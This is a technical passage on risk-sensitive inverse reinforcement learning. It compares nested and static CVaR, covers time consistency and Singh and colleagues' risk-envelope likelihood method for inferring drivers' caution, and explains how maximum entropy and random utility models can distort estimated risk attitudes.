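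The nested and static measures can even differ on whether a prospect is good. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives the example of a series of stages that each bring a gain of 1 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.15$, one stage is valued at a loss of 1/3. Under the nested measure, ten stages are valued at a loss ten times as large, about 3.3. Under the static measure, they are valued at a gain of about 4.9, because enough losses to cancel the gains are very unlikely.

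A nested assessment also depends on when the person learns things. Suppose a crash costing 20 happens only if two warnings come in a row, each with probability 0.1. A driver who learns the outcome all at once assesses this 1 percent risk at $0.01 \times 20 / 0.1 = 2$. A nested driver who hears about the first warning separately assesses it at 20, even though the costs and probabilities are the same, because a crash fills the worst tenth after the first warning, and the first warning fills the worst tenth at the start. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) notes that for traders who repeatedly adjust their positions, the assessment likewise depends on how often they decide. Describing a driver's caution therefore includes specifying the length of a stage in the driving model.

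Singh and colleagues call their measure dynamic, meaning it consists of one assessment for each stage. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that researchers often use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although a dynamic measure need not be nested.

### Keeping to a plan

The main argument for nesting is time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the standard definition. If two plans have the same immediate cost, and a time-consistent person will rate the first no worse than the second at the next stage whatever happens in between, that person also rates the first no worse today.

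CVaR of the total can violate this, as Gagne and Dayan (2021) show with a small decision problem in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. Here is the problem restated in terms of a driver's costs. With probability 0.9, the road is clear and the driver incurs no cost. Otherwise there is a jam. Waiting in it costs 2, while taking a side street costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

At home, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of cases is exactly the jam. Waiting costs 2 there and the side street costs 1.3 on average, so the driver plans to take the side street. Once in the jam, the driver considers the worst tenth of what can still happen. The side street now costs 4 in those cases, so the driver waits, abandoning the plan even though it already allowed for the jam.

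Gagne and Dayan compare two ways to avoid such reversals. A precommitted person keeps judging everything from the starting point. Every outcome in the jam already belonged to the worst tenth, so this driver uses $\alpha = 1$ there and takes the side street as planned. A nested person applies $\alpha = 0.1$ at each stage and anticipates this when planning. This driver knows at home that waiting will look better in the jam, and so plans from the start to wait there.

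Singh and colleagues, following earlier work in operations research, argue that a rational assessment over time must have the nested form. A partial counterexample is the precommitted driver, who also carries out every plan, by changing $\alpha$ along the way. With the nested form, the assessments also agree from one stage to the next while the attitude to risk stays fixed.

Few risk measures provide this agreement when applied to the total cost. *Distributional Deep Hedging* cites a theorem that, among measures that depend only on the probability of each cost, only the entropic family does so under mild conditions. The entropic measure averages the exponential of the total cost. This exponential is a product over the stages, so nesting the measure gives the same result as applying it once. The expected cost and the worst case are the two extremes of the entropic measure. Anyone who uses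 CVaR at a level between these extremes has to choose between nesting it and applying it to the total.

Nesting can lead to extreme caution. In an extended version of the jam problem, Gagne and Dayan's nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent crossing a grid above a lava pit. The agent earned 3 for reaching the goal on the right, lost 2 for leaving on the left, and lost 15 for falling into the lava. It sometimes slipped downwards, twice as often when it moved towards the goal. At $\alpha = 0.18$, the nested agent gave up at once, while the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every position. An agent that reapplied CVaR to the remaining total set out for the goal but turned back after slipping.

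Such a task could show which version describes people, but Gagne and Dayan only simulated it. They also had the choices of 792 people in a simpler two-step task, but all three versions fitted those choices equally well. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the assumption in risk-sensitive IRL that people use the nested form.

### Computing the best plan for the total cost

Nesting is also more practical, because a nested planner can use a version of the Bellman equation that depends only on the current state. A planner who minimises CVaR of the total also needs some information about the past.

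One reliable method keeps track of the cost accumulated so far. It rests on another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}[\max(Z - z, 0)] \right).$$

In the two-stage example, the best threshold $z$ is 20, and the formula gives $20 + 0.01 \times 20/0.1 = 22$, as before. For any fixed $z$, the planner only has to minimise the average of a function of the total cost, which ordinary dynamic programming can do if the state includes the accumulated cost. The planner then repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The method is slow because the accumulated cost can take very many values.

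In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Many researchers adopted the idea. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can fail to find the best plan, however finely the computer divides the risk levels. The method that tracks accumulated cost does not have this problem.

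For example, a driver with $\alpha = 0.5$ meets either a slow lorry or roadworks, with equal probability. The roadworks cost 4. Behind the lorry, waiting costs 5, and overtaking costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. The worst half of cases costs 5 on average if the driver plans to wait and 6 if the driver plans to overtake, so the best plan is to wait.

The risk-level method divides the worst half between the two situations. Let $s$ be the lorry's share. Waiting then has an assessed cost of $5s + 4(1-s) = 4 + s$. Overtaking has a cost of $4 + 4s$ up to $s = 0.5$ and $8 - 4s$ beyond it. For each $s$, the method finds the driver's better choice, which is to wait up to $s = 0.8$ and overtake above it. It then takes the $s$ at which the better choice has the highest cost, which is 4.8 at $s = 0.8$.

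No plan does that well, because the calculation lets the driver respond to each value of $s$. A real driver has to choose a plan first, and that plan determines which cases are worst. If the driver waits, the worst half of cases all involve the lorry, so $s$ is 1. But at that risk level the method's policy is to overtake.

Godbout and Durand (2025) showed in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this kind of conflict explains the failures. They proved that, when outcomes are measured as costs, the method never overstates the CVaR of the policy it evaluates, and that it is exact only when the policy takes the actions in question at the risk levels implied by the true worst cases. A policy that ignores the risk level can't produce a conflict, so the method evaluates it correctly.

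Godbout and Durand also showed that a single solution cannot cover every degree of caution. In the example that Hau and colleagues had used, people who start at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there, so no single policy based on the state and the risk level works for all three. They recommend computing a separate policy for each starting level. This would take a lot of computation in IRL, because the starting level is one of the unknowns.

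### When past gains and losses matter

Expected utility offers a third way to assess a sequence. Lazzati and Metelli's demonstrator maximises the average utility $U$ of the total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[ U\left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h \right) \right].$$

Such a person is also consistent over time, as long as the utility always applies to the total, including what they have already earned. The best choice then depends on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the safe option when they have earned nothing so far, and the gamble when they already have €1,000.

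A utility equal to the square root of the total produces this pattern if the gamble succeeds half the time. If the person starts with nothing, the safe option has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble averages 6.12. If they start with €1,000, the utilities are 32.40 and 32.77, so they now prefer the gamble. The person's policy is history-dependent because the choice depends on the accumulated reward as well as the present state.

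A nested coherent measure can't reproduce the reversal, because translation invariance means the €1,000 already in hand doesn't affect the choice. Precommitted CVaR responds to the past, but often in the opposite direction. In Gagne and Dayan's simulations, an agent that had got past a danger safely became more cautious, because only very bad outcomes could still put it among the worst cases. They call this an inverted house-money effect, after gamblers' tendency to take more risks with their winnings.

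Lazzati and Metelli also prove that ignoring the past can be costly. They construct a problem in which the best memoryless policy, which considers only the present state and the time step, falls short of the best policy by 0.5 in expected utility. The person first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble for 1 that succeeds about 65 percent of the time. The utility is almost flat for totals between 0.5 and 1.5 and then rises steeply:

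| Total reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.99 |

Always taking the safe reward and always gambling each have an expected utility of 2.6. Gambling only after receiving the 1 raises it to 3.0, a gap of about 0.4 with these printed values. The gap can reach the full 0.5 if the problem has five steps instead of four, because the utility scale runs from 0 to the number of steps. The example is deliberately extreme, and a smoother utility would usually make memory less valuable.

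Some evidence suggests that people do use their memory of past rewards. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on the reward accumulated so far. The questions included this amount, which may have encouraged people to consider it.

An algorithm can plan for such a person by adding the accumulated reward to the state, as with CVaR of the total. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but rounding the rewards to a grid keeps that number manageable. If the rewards are unknown, as in IRL, the accumulated reward is also unknown, and the state would have to include the entire sequence of past states and actions.

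### Preparing and reacting

Singh and colleagues use the nested form to model their demonstrator. They assume that a new disturbance arrives every $N$ time steps and lasts until the next. In their driving simulator, the car ahead started a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds.

Each planning stage lasts $N$ steps and has two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver knows the current manoeuvre but not the next one, and tries to reach a position from which any of the possible manoeuvres is manageable, for example by widening the gap to the car ahead. The next manoeuvre then begins, and the driver responds to it in the "react" phase, for example by braking when the car ahead brakes. This phase takes up the last $n_d$ steps of the stage. The observer learns the delay $n_d$ from the recordings.

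The driver looks ahead over $T$ disturbances, or $TN$ time steps. If $C_t$ is the cost accumulated during stage $t$, the driver minimises

$$\rho_0\Big(C_0 + \rho_1\big(C_1 + \dots + \rho_{T-1}(C_{T-1})\big)\Big).$$

After carrying out the first stage of the plan, the driver makes a new plan that again covers $T$ disturbances. With $T = 1$, this is the earlier model of Majumdar and colleagues.

The regular timing implies that people treat the world as changing only at fixed moments. A real driver may worry all the time about sudden braking, and shorter stages would change the nested assessment. The model also draws each disturbance from the same list whatever the driver does, so tailgating, for example, can't make the car ahead more likely to brake. Lazzati and Metelli criticise this as more restrictive than the usual decision process, in which actions can affect the probabilities.

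Every $\rho_t$ uses the same risk envelope, so the driver is equally cautious at each stage, whether the drive so far has gone well or badly. Earlier events affect the driver's choices only through the current positions and speeds. The model therefore doesn't describe someone who becomes more careful after a near miss.

Limiting the horizon means assuming that people ignore what lies beyond the next few disturbances. Singh and colleagues justify this with studies in which people looked only a short way ahead when making decisions under uncertainty. Because people replan at each stage, their behaviour can be time-inconsistent even though the risk measure is time-consistent. For example, a driver with $T = 2$ plans the second stage as if nothing came after it, but on reaching that stage sees one more disturbance ahead and may change the plan.

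### The risk-sensitive Bellman recursion

A reaction can be any sequence of steering and pedal movements, and the driver needs a reaction for each possible manoeuvre. To make the problem tractable, Singh and colleagues replace these plans with a finite library of control trajectories, each $N$ steps long. They suggest building the library by grouping similar recorded trajectories. The driver picks one trajectory at the start of each stage and follows it to the end.

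This simplification removes the react phase, so a driver in the model can't respond to a manoeuvre that begins mid-stage until the next stage starts. The model assumes that people commit to short bursts of control, which is more plausible for a second or so than for longer. It also assumes that the library contains something close to whatever they do.

The planning problem is now a game of alternating moves, in which the driver picks a trajectory and chance picks a manoeuvre. Let $s$ be the situation at the start of a stage, including the manoeuvre in progress, and let $s_j$ be the situation that follows if the next manoeuvre is $w_j$. With $L$ possible manoeuvres and the risk envelope $P$, the assessed cost of trajectory $u$ is

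$$Q_t(s,u) = \max_{q \in P} \sum_{j=1}^{L} q(j) \left[ C(s,u,w_j) + \min_{u'} Q_{t+1}(s_j, u') \right].$$

The last stage has no future term, so the algorithm starts there. It assesses every trajectory, keeps the lowest cost for each situation, and adds it to the costs of the stage before. It repeats this back to the present, where the best choice is the trajectory with the lowest $Q_0$. The equation has the same structure as the risk-neutral Bellman equation, except that it takes the average under the worst distribution in the envelope, which can differ between situations and trajectories.

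Suppose the driver who chooses between staying close and hanging back faces that choice twice, with a weight on braking between 0 and 0.2 each time. In the second stage, the assessed cost is 4 for staying close and 3 for hanging back, as before, so the driver will hang back. This adds 3 to both options in the first stage, where the driver compares 7 with 6. The envelope allows braking up to twice its true weight at each stage, and so up to four times the true weight for braking in both.

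The calculation grows quickly with the horizon. With four manoeuvres and a library of ten trajectories, looking two disturbances ahead requires $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ assessments in the last stage, and looking three ahead requires 16,000. The observer must repeat them all for every envelope and set of cost weights under consideration. The recursion describes a driver who always picks the best trajectory in the library, so for estimation Singh and colleagues soften the minimum to allow for imperfect choices.

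## The likelihood and how it is maximised

Singh and colleagues fit the model by searching for the risk envelope and cost weights that make the recorded driving most probable. This is an ordinary optimisation problem over at most a few dozen numbers only because they first restrict the shapes the envelope can take and the actions the driver can choose.

### An envelope with adjustable sides

The method estimates how deep each side of the envelope cuts into the simplex, with the directions fixed in advance. Let $a_1, \dots, a_M$ be fixed vectors, each perpendicular to one flat side of the envelope. The envelope is then

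$$P_r = \{\, v \in \Delta : \; a_j^\top v \le b(j) - r(j), \quad j = 1, \dots, M \,\}.$$

Here $b(j)$ is the largest value of $a_j^\top v$ on the simplex $\Delta$. When $r(j) = 0$, the side touches the simplex but cuts nothing off. A larger offset $r(j)$ moves the side inwards and shrinks the envelope. If all the offsets are zero, the driver considers only the worst case.

In the driving experiment, the car ahead had four possible manoeuvres, and Singh and colleagues used eight vectors to set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each. For the upper limit on braking, the vector has a 1 for braking and zeros elsewhere, and $b(j)$ is 1, so the condition becomes $q(\text{brake}) \le 1 - r(j)$. For the lower limit, the vector has a $-1$ for braking instead, and $b(j)$ is 0, so the condition becomes $q(\text{brake}) \ge r(j)$.

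With eight limits, the model can reproduce CVaR at any level, because the envelope of CVaR needs only upper limits. It can also reproduce the half-and-half mixture of average and worst case that accounted for Allais's lottery choices, which needs only lower limits. But it can't restrict two manoeuvres jointly, so it can't represent a driver who thinks that braking and lane changes each happen up to 40 percent of the time, but no more than half the time together. With enough vectors the method could recover any polytope, and Singh and colleagues suggest taking their directions from the linear-programming method.

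The offsets must also leave at least one distribution in the envelope. If the lower limits add up to more than 1, for example, the envelope is empty. The permissible offsets themselves form a polytope, so this condition is easy to enforce during the search.

The other unknowns are the weights $c$ on the cost features, which again sum to 1.

### A short list of things the driver might do

The library of control trajectories also keeps the likelihood computable. To compute the probability of one plan, the observer must divide by a sum over every plan the driver might have made. Without a library, this sum would cover infinitely many plans, and Singh and colleagues judged sampling unworkable and the usual approximation too imprecise.

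The method builds the library with K-means clustering, which sorts the recorded inputs into a chosen number of groups of similar trajectories and keeps the average of each group. Each driver gets a separate library, with 15 trajectories for the first planning stage and 5 for the second, because people probably plan the more distant stage in less detail. For each recorded segment, the method finds the library trajectory closest to what the driver did and treats it as the driver's choice.

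This rounding could matter most for the events of greatest interest. If a driver makes one emergency stop in a minute of data, the clustering may group it with gentler braking, and the likelihood will then be computed as if the driver had braked more gently.

### The soft recursion

To allow for imperfect choices at later stages, Singh and colleagues replace the minimum in the risk-sensitive Bellman recursion with a soft minimum,

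$$\text{softmin}_u\, f(u) = -\log \sum_u e^{-f(u)},$$

so the assessed cost of trajectory $u$ in situation $s$ becomes

$$\tilde Q_t(s,u) = \max_{q \in P_r} \sum_{j=1}^{L} q(j) \left[ C(s,u,w_j) + \text{softmin}_{u'}\, \tilde Q_{t+1}(s_j, u') \right].$$

The soft minimum is smooth, which helps when the method has to calculate how the likelihood changes with the unknowns.

Suppose the driver of the running example gives braking a weight of 0.2, so that staying close has an assessed cost of 4 and hanging back has a cost of 3. The soft minimum of the two is 2.69, which is lower than either. Under the economists' account of noise as hidden advantages of the options, this is because having both options available is worth more than having either alone. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula, for rewards, as the expected value of the best option when the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution.

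Singh and colleagues used a different soft minimum in their experiments because it was numerically more stable. It is the average cost of the options, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. In the example it is 3.27, above the true minimum of 3, so this version describes a driver who expects to make mistakes later. The two versions can lead to different predictions because the logarithmic formula favours a position with ten equally good ways to continue over a position with only one, while the average treats them the same.

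### The likelihood

At the first stage, the driver chooses from the library according to the Boltzmann model, so the probability $P(u \mid s)$ of trajectory $u$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta \tilde Q_0(s,u)}$. Since the driver makes a new plan at the start of every segment, the method treats the segments as separate choices. The average log-likelihood of $n$ segments, with chosen trajectories $u_i$ in situations $s_i$, is

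$$\ell(r,c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ -\beta \tilde Q_0(s_i,u_i) - \log \sum_{u} e^{-\beta \tilde Q_0(s_i,u)} \right].$$

The search covers $r$ and $c$ only, with $\beta$ held at a value set beforehand.

In the running example, the costs are known and there is one stage, so the only unknown that matters is the highest weight that the driver gives to braking. With $\beta = 1$, the ten observed choices, eight of them to hang back, have these log-likelihoods in total:

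| Highest weight on braking | Probability of hanging back | Log-likelihood of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (risk-neutral) | 0.27 | −11.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | −6.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | −5.13 |
| 0.219 | 0.80 | −5.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −6.49 |

The likelihood is highest at a weight of 0.219, where the predicted frequency equals the observed one. The log-likelihood there is 6.13 higher than under the risk-neutral model, so the best fit makes the choices about 460 times as probable. The ten choices are much less informative about the exact weight. The usual 95 percent interval, which includes every weight whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, runs from about 0.15 to 0.31.

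### Which way to move the sides

With one unknown, we can find the maximum by trying values. The method estimates eight offsets and several cost weights, so it computes the gradient (the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest) and takes a small step in that direction.

The assessed cost of a trajectory is the solution of a linear program, which finds the worst distribution in the envelope. To see how it responds to the offsets, suppose a trajectory costs 10 if the car ahead brakes, 4 if it changes lanes, 2 if it does nothing and 1 if it accelerates, and that each probability has to lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The worst distribution starts with 0.1 for each manoeuvre and gives as much of the remaining 0.6 as possible to the costliest ones. Braking reaches its upper limit of 0.5, and the last 0.2 goes to the lane change. The assessed cost is

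$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.5.$$

If the upper limit on braking falls slightly, some weight moves from braking to the lane change, and the assessed cost falls at a rate of $10 - 4 = 6$. If the lower limit on acceleration rises, weight moves from the lane change to acceleration, and the cost falls at a rate of 3. These rates are the dual variables of the linear program. A solver returns them along with the solution, so the gradient requires almost no extra computation. A limit that doesn't affect the solution, like either limit on the lane change here, has a dual variable of zero.

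Let $\mu$ be the list of dual variables. At the last stage, the gradient of the assessed cost in the offsets is $-\mu$, because a larger offset always tightens its limit. The gradient of the log-likelihood compares this quantity for the trajectories that the model expects with the same quantity for the trajectories that the driver chose:

$$\nabla_r\, \ell = \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \sum_u P(u \mid s_i)\, \nabla_r \tilde Q_0(s_i,u) - \nabla_r \tilde Q_0(s_i,u_i) \right].$$

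Take the running example at a weight of 0.2, which corresponds to an offset of 0.8. Staying close costs 20 if the car ahead brakes and nothing otherwise, so its dual variable is 20. Hanging back costs the same either way and has a dual variable of 0. The model expects the driver to stay close 26.9 percent of the time, but the driver did so only 20 percent of the time. The gradient is therefore

$$-20 \times 0.269 + 20 \times 0.2 = -1.38.$$

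It is negative, so the method lowers the offset and widens the envelope. With a step size of 0.01, the offset falls from 0.8 to 0.786 and the weight on braking rises to 0.214. The log-likelihood of the ten choices improves from −5.13 to −5.01, which is most of the possible gain.

After each step, the method checks whether the new offsets still leave a non-empty envelope. If they don't, it moves to the nearest offsets that do. This is projected gradient ascent.

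As with the linear-programming method, these choices provide no information about the lower limit on braking, so the gradient with respect to that limit is zero throughout. If the search starts with the limit at 0, it stays there. Only the upper end of the resulting envelope, which runs from 0 to 0.219, comes from the data, even though the envelope's width suggests a driver with serious doubts about how often the car ahead brakes. The position of an estimated envelope is therefore stronger evidence of caution than its width is of ambiguity.

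### Updating the cost weights

The gradient with respect to the cost weights has the same form, with features in place of dual variables. For each trajectory, the method computes the expected value of every feature under the worst distribution in the envelope. It then compares the average of these values over the trajectories the model predicts with their average over the trajectories the driver chose. If the driver's choices are less jerky than the model predicts, the weight on jerkiness rises.

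*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that for ordinary IRL with a linear reward, maximising the expected likelihood is equivalent to adjusting the weights until the model's average features match the demonstrator's. Singh and colleagues use an update of the same form but weight the features by pessimistic probabilities, so the model matches the features the driver would expect under those probabilities rather than the actual averages.

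The weights must stay non-negative and sum to 1, so the method updates them by entropic mirror descent. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of the step size times its gradient, then divides by the total. This keeps the weights non-negative without a projection step. For example, if the weights are 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for comfort, and the gradients times the step size are 0.1 and −0.1, the products are 0.774 and 0.271, and dividing by their total gives 0.74 and 0.26.

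When the driver looks ahead over two disturbances, the algorithm calculates the second-stage gradients first. It averages them over the second-stage trajectories using Boltzmann weights, then over the disturbances using the worst-case distribution. It then adds the result to the first-stage gradient.

The averaging is exact for the logarithmic soft minimum. Singh and colleagues state that the gradient has the same form for the Boltzmann-weighted average they used in the experiments, but that average's derivative has another term because the weights change with the costs. In the running example at a weight of 0.2, their formula gives a slope of 5.4 for the soft minimum, but the true slope is 1.4. The difference affects only how the second stage influences the first. Steps based on this formula may still improve the likelihood, but they don't follow its exact gradient.

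### How much work it takes

Each of the 15 first-stage trajectories requires one linear program. Each trajectory can lead to 4 disturbances, and after each disturbance the driver has 5 trajectories to assess, which adds $15 \times 4 \times 5 = 300$ more programs. One segment therefore requires 315 linear programs. A minute of driving contains 40 segments of 1.5 seconds, so every gradient step requires 12,600. Each program has only four unknowns, but a third stage with 5 trajectories would raise the number per segment from 315 to 6,315.

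This structure resembles the nested fixed point algorithm from economics, which Rawat and Rust describe. An outer loop adjusts the unknown rewards, and an inner loop solves the person's planning problem for each candidate set of rewards. That problem usually has an infinite horizon, so the algorithm has to repeat the Bellman calculation until the values stop changing. Singh and colleagues' driver looks only two disturbances ahead, so a single backward pass is enough.

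### What the method gives up

Unlike the linear-programming method, maximum likelihood has no guaranteed outer bound or convergence theorem, and the search may not find the best fit. The likelihood can have several peaks because the assessed cost multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown cost weights. A search that only moves uphill can stop at a lower peak, and where it stops may depend on where it started. Starting from several points is a common precaution, but it doesn't guarantee finding the highest peak.

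The surface also has kinks, where the gradient is not unique. Suppose the observer in the running example sets an upper limit of 0.2 on braking and a lower limit of 0.8 on driving on. With only two events, these are the same restriction. Tightening either limit reduces the assessed cost of staying close at a rate of 20, but loosening only one changes nothing, since the other still holds. The solver can assign the effect to either limit, and the two choices give different gradients. Mathematicians call such a linear program degenerate.

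A different ambiguity arises when more than one distribution is a worst case. Hanging back has a cost of 3 whether or not the car ahead brakes, so every distribution in the envelope is a worst case. If different features make up that cost in the two events, the gradient with respect to the cost weights depends on which distribution the solver returns.

A randomly chosen combination of offsets and weights almost never lies on a kink, but an optimiser doesn't choose its points at random, and the best fit may well be at one. Singh and colleagues use two rules of thumb. If a limit has no effect on the envelope, they increase its offset by 0.01, as long as this doesn't empty the envelope. If the costs make several distributions equally bad, they alter the costs slightly to break the tie. More careful methods exist, such as sampling gradients around the kink, but they describe optimising functions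 with kinks as an active area of research.

### Caution or consistency

The fit of the running example assumed that $\beta$ was 1. If $\beta$ is unknown, the ten choices can't determine both $\beta$ and the weight on braking, $q$. The probability of hanging back depends only on the product $\beta\,(20q - 3)$, so every pair of values for which this product is $\log 4$ predicts hanging back 80 percent of the time and has a log-likelihood of −5.00.

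| Weight on braking | $\beta$ | Predicted probability of staying close on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 6.93 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.219 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The first driver is slightly cautious and very consistent, and the last considers only the worst case but chooses almost at random. They can be told apart by their choices in a second kind of situation, which the last column covers. The driver has the same two options, but staying close always costs 0 and hanging back costs 3. Risk plays no part there, so the choices determine $\beta$ whatever the weight is. With $\beta$ known, the choices behind the unpredictable car determine the weight.

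If the observer fixes $\beta$ at the wrong value, the estimated attitude to risk will be wrong too. Suppose the true weight is 0.2 and the observer assumes a $\beta$ of 1. A driver whose $\beta$ is actually 2 hangs back 88 percent of the time, and the observer infers a weight of 0.25. A driver whose $\beta$ is 0.5 hangs back 62 percent of the time, and the observer infers 0.175. The observer therefore overestimates the caution of people who are more consistent than assumed and underestimates it in people who are less consistent. If the costs are also unknown, part of the error can appear in the estimated cost weights instead.

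The trade-off is limited because no positive $\beta$ makes a risk-neutral driver prefer hanging back at these costs. This matters for the comparison with risk-neutral IRL. To match the data, the risk-neutral model would need a $\beta$ of −1.39, which describes someone who prefers higher costs. An observer who doubts the assumed $\beta$ may therefore be unsure how cautious the driver is, but would have to change the costs, rather than choose another positive $\beta$, to make the behaviour consistent with risk neutrality.

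### How noise can turn into risk seeking

Singh and colleagues took their likelihood from maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The original version assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, including their random events. As a side effect, it can model people as risk-seeking even though its equations contain no explicit attitude to risk.

If events are random, a natural way to extend the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories is to multiply the probability of the events by the exponential of minus the total cost. With $\beta = 1$, the running example has these weights:

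- staying close while the car ahead drives on: $0.9 \times e^{0} = 0.9$
- staying close while it brakes: $0.1 \times e^{-20}$, which is practically 0
- hanging back, in either case: $e^{-3} = 0.05$ in total.

After the trajectory weights are divided by their sum, the trajectory model predicts that the driver hangs back 5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under the ordinary risk-neutral model. The trajectory model in effect lets the driver choose whether the car ahead brakes. It implies that the car almost never brakes if the driver stays close, although it actually brakes one time in ten whatever the driver does.

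*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as accepting a small "log cost" for luck. An event with probability $p$ has a log cost of $\log(1/p)$, which is only 0.69 for a favourable coin toss. Its example, adapted from Ziebart's thesis, is a traveller who can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a loss of 100. The safe path always has the higher average return, but the trajectory model favours the shortcut if the traveller is impatient enough.

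Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to a single step of the recursion. Written with costs, the trajectory model assesses the future as

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-V(x')}\right]$$

instead of $\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$. One good outcome can dominate this expression, however bad the others are. It is also the entropic risk measure with $\gamma = -1$, the opposite sign to a risk-averse person's. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) makes the same connection, noting that the objective also follows from a risk-seeking utility function.

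In IRL, raising the penalty for a collision therefore can't produce caution. In the running example, the trajectory model gives staying close an effective penalty of 0.105, whether the penalty for a collision is 20 or 20 million. Even if hanging back carried no penalty, the model would predict it only 53 percent of the time. To fit a cautious driver, the analyst would have to add a separate penalty for being close to the car ahead that applies even when there is no collision.

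Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with the principle of maximum causal entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the choice of an action must not depend on later states in the trajectory. The noise then applies only to the person's actions, and random events keep their actual probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same condition to large populations of interacting agents. When there are no random events, the causal and trajectory versions agree.

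Singh and colleagues' recursion keeps this separation. It takes the soft minimum over the driver's trajectories, then applies the risk measure, which handles the disturbances, to the result. If the envelope contains only the actual distribution, the risk measure becomes the expected cost and the recursion becomes the causal model. This special case is their risk-neutral benchmark, so the benchmark isn't implicitly risk-seeking, which would have given the risk-sensitive model an unfair advantage.

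### When more risk aversion predicts less caution

Adding noise to expected utility can also make a model predict more risk-taking as the risk aversion parameter increases. Economists call a model that adds random noise to the value of each option a random utility model, and the Boltzmann model is the most common one. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, considered pairs of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. They proved that with the two standard families of utility functions, random utility models have this problem for every such pair once the parameter is high enough.

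Their result concerns gains. Suppose a person chooses between a sure gain of 3 and a 50 percent chance of 10, with the exponential utility $u(m) = (1 - e^{-\lambda m})/\lambda$. The parameter $\lambda$ measures risk aversion, and near 0 the person is risk-neutral. As $\lambda$ grows, only a much better gamble could make the person give up the sure gain. But all utilities also shrink towards 0, so the difference in utility between the two options becomes small compared with the noise. The predicted probability of the safe choice therefore rises and then falls back towards one half.

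The table shows this for noise of the usual size. In the last column, the noise applies to certainty equivalents instead. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds just as good.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the safe choice, noise on utility | Probability of the safe choice, noise on certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
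| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

If the noise is on utility, a person who makes the safe choice 52 percent of the time could be either mildly or extremely risk-averse. The predicted probability of the safe choice stays below 90 percent at every $\lambda$, so for someone who takes the sure gain nine times in ten, the maximum likelihood estimate is a moderate value of about 0.55, where that probability peaks.

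The problem arises at realistic levels of risk aversion. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person chooses between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. With exponential utility, the person prefers the sure amount once the risk aversion parameter exceeds 0.02, but above 0.11 the model predicts that the gamble becomes more likely to be chosen as risk aversion rises. Apesteguia and Ballester also re-estimated risk aversion from the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, using the other standard family, in which utility is a power of the amount. The random utility model gave an average of 0.66. A model that puts the noise on the risk aversion parameter itself, which they prove is always free of the problem, gave 0.75. The bias was largest for the most risk-averse participants, for whom the random utility model gave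 1.46 and the other model 1.87.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but think it goes too far. They argue that it isn't always clear that more risk aversion should lead to safe choices more often, and they propose weaker conditions. Some commonly used models satisfy these conditions, including the one with exponential utility and noise on certainty equivalents.

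Risk-sensitive IRL resembles that model. A coherent risk measure assesses a sure cost of 3 at exactly 3, so the assessed cost of an uncertain option is its certainty equivalent, and the noise is in the same units as the costs. When only one of the two options is certain, widening the envelope leaves that option's assessed cost unchanged and can only raise the other's, so the predicted probability of choosing the certain option (hanging back, in the running example) never falls as caution increases.

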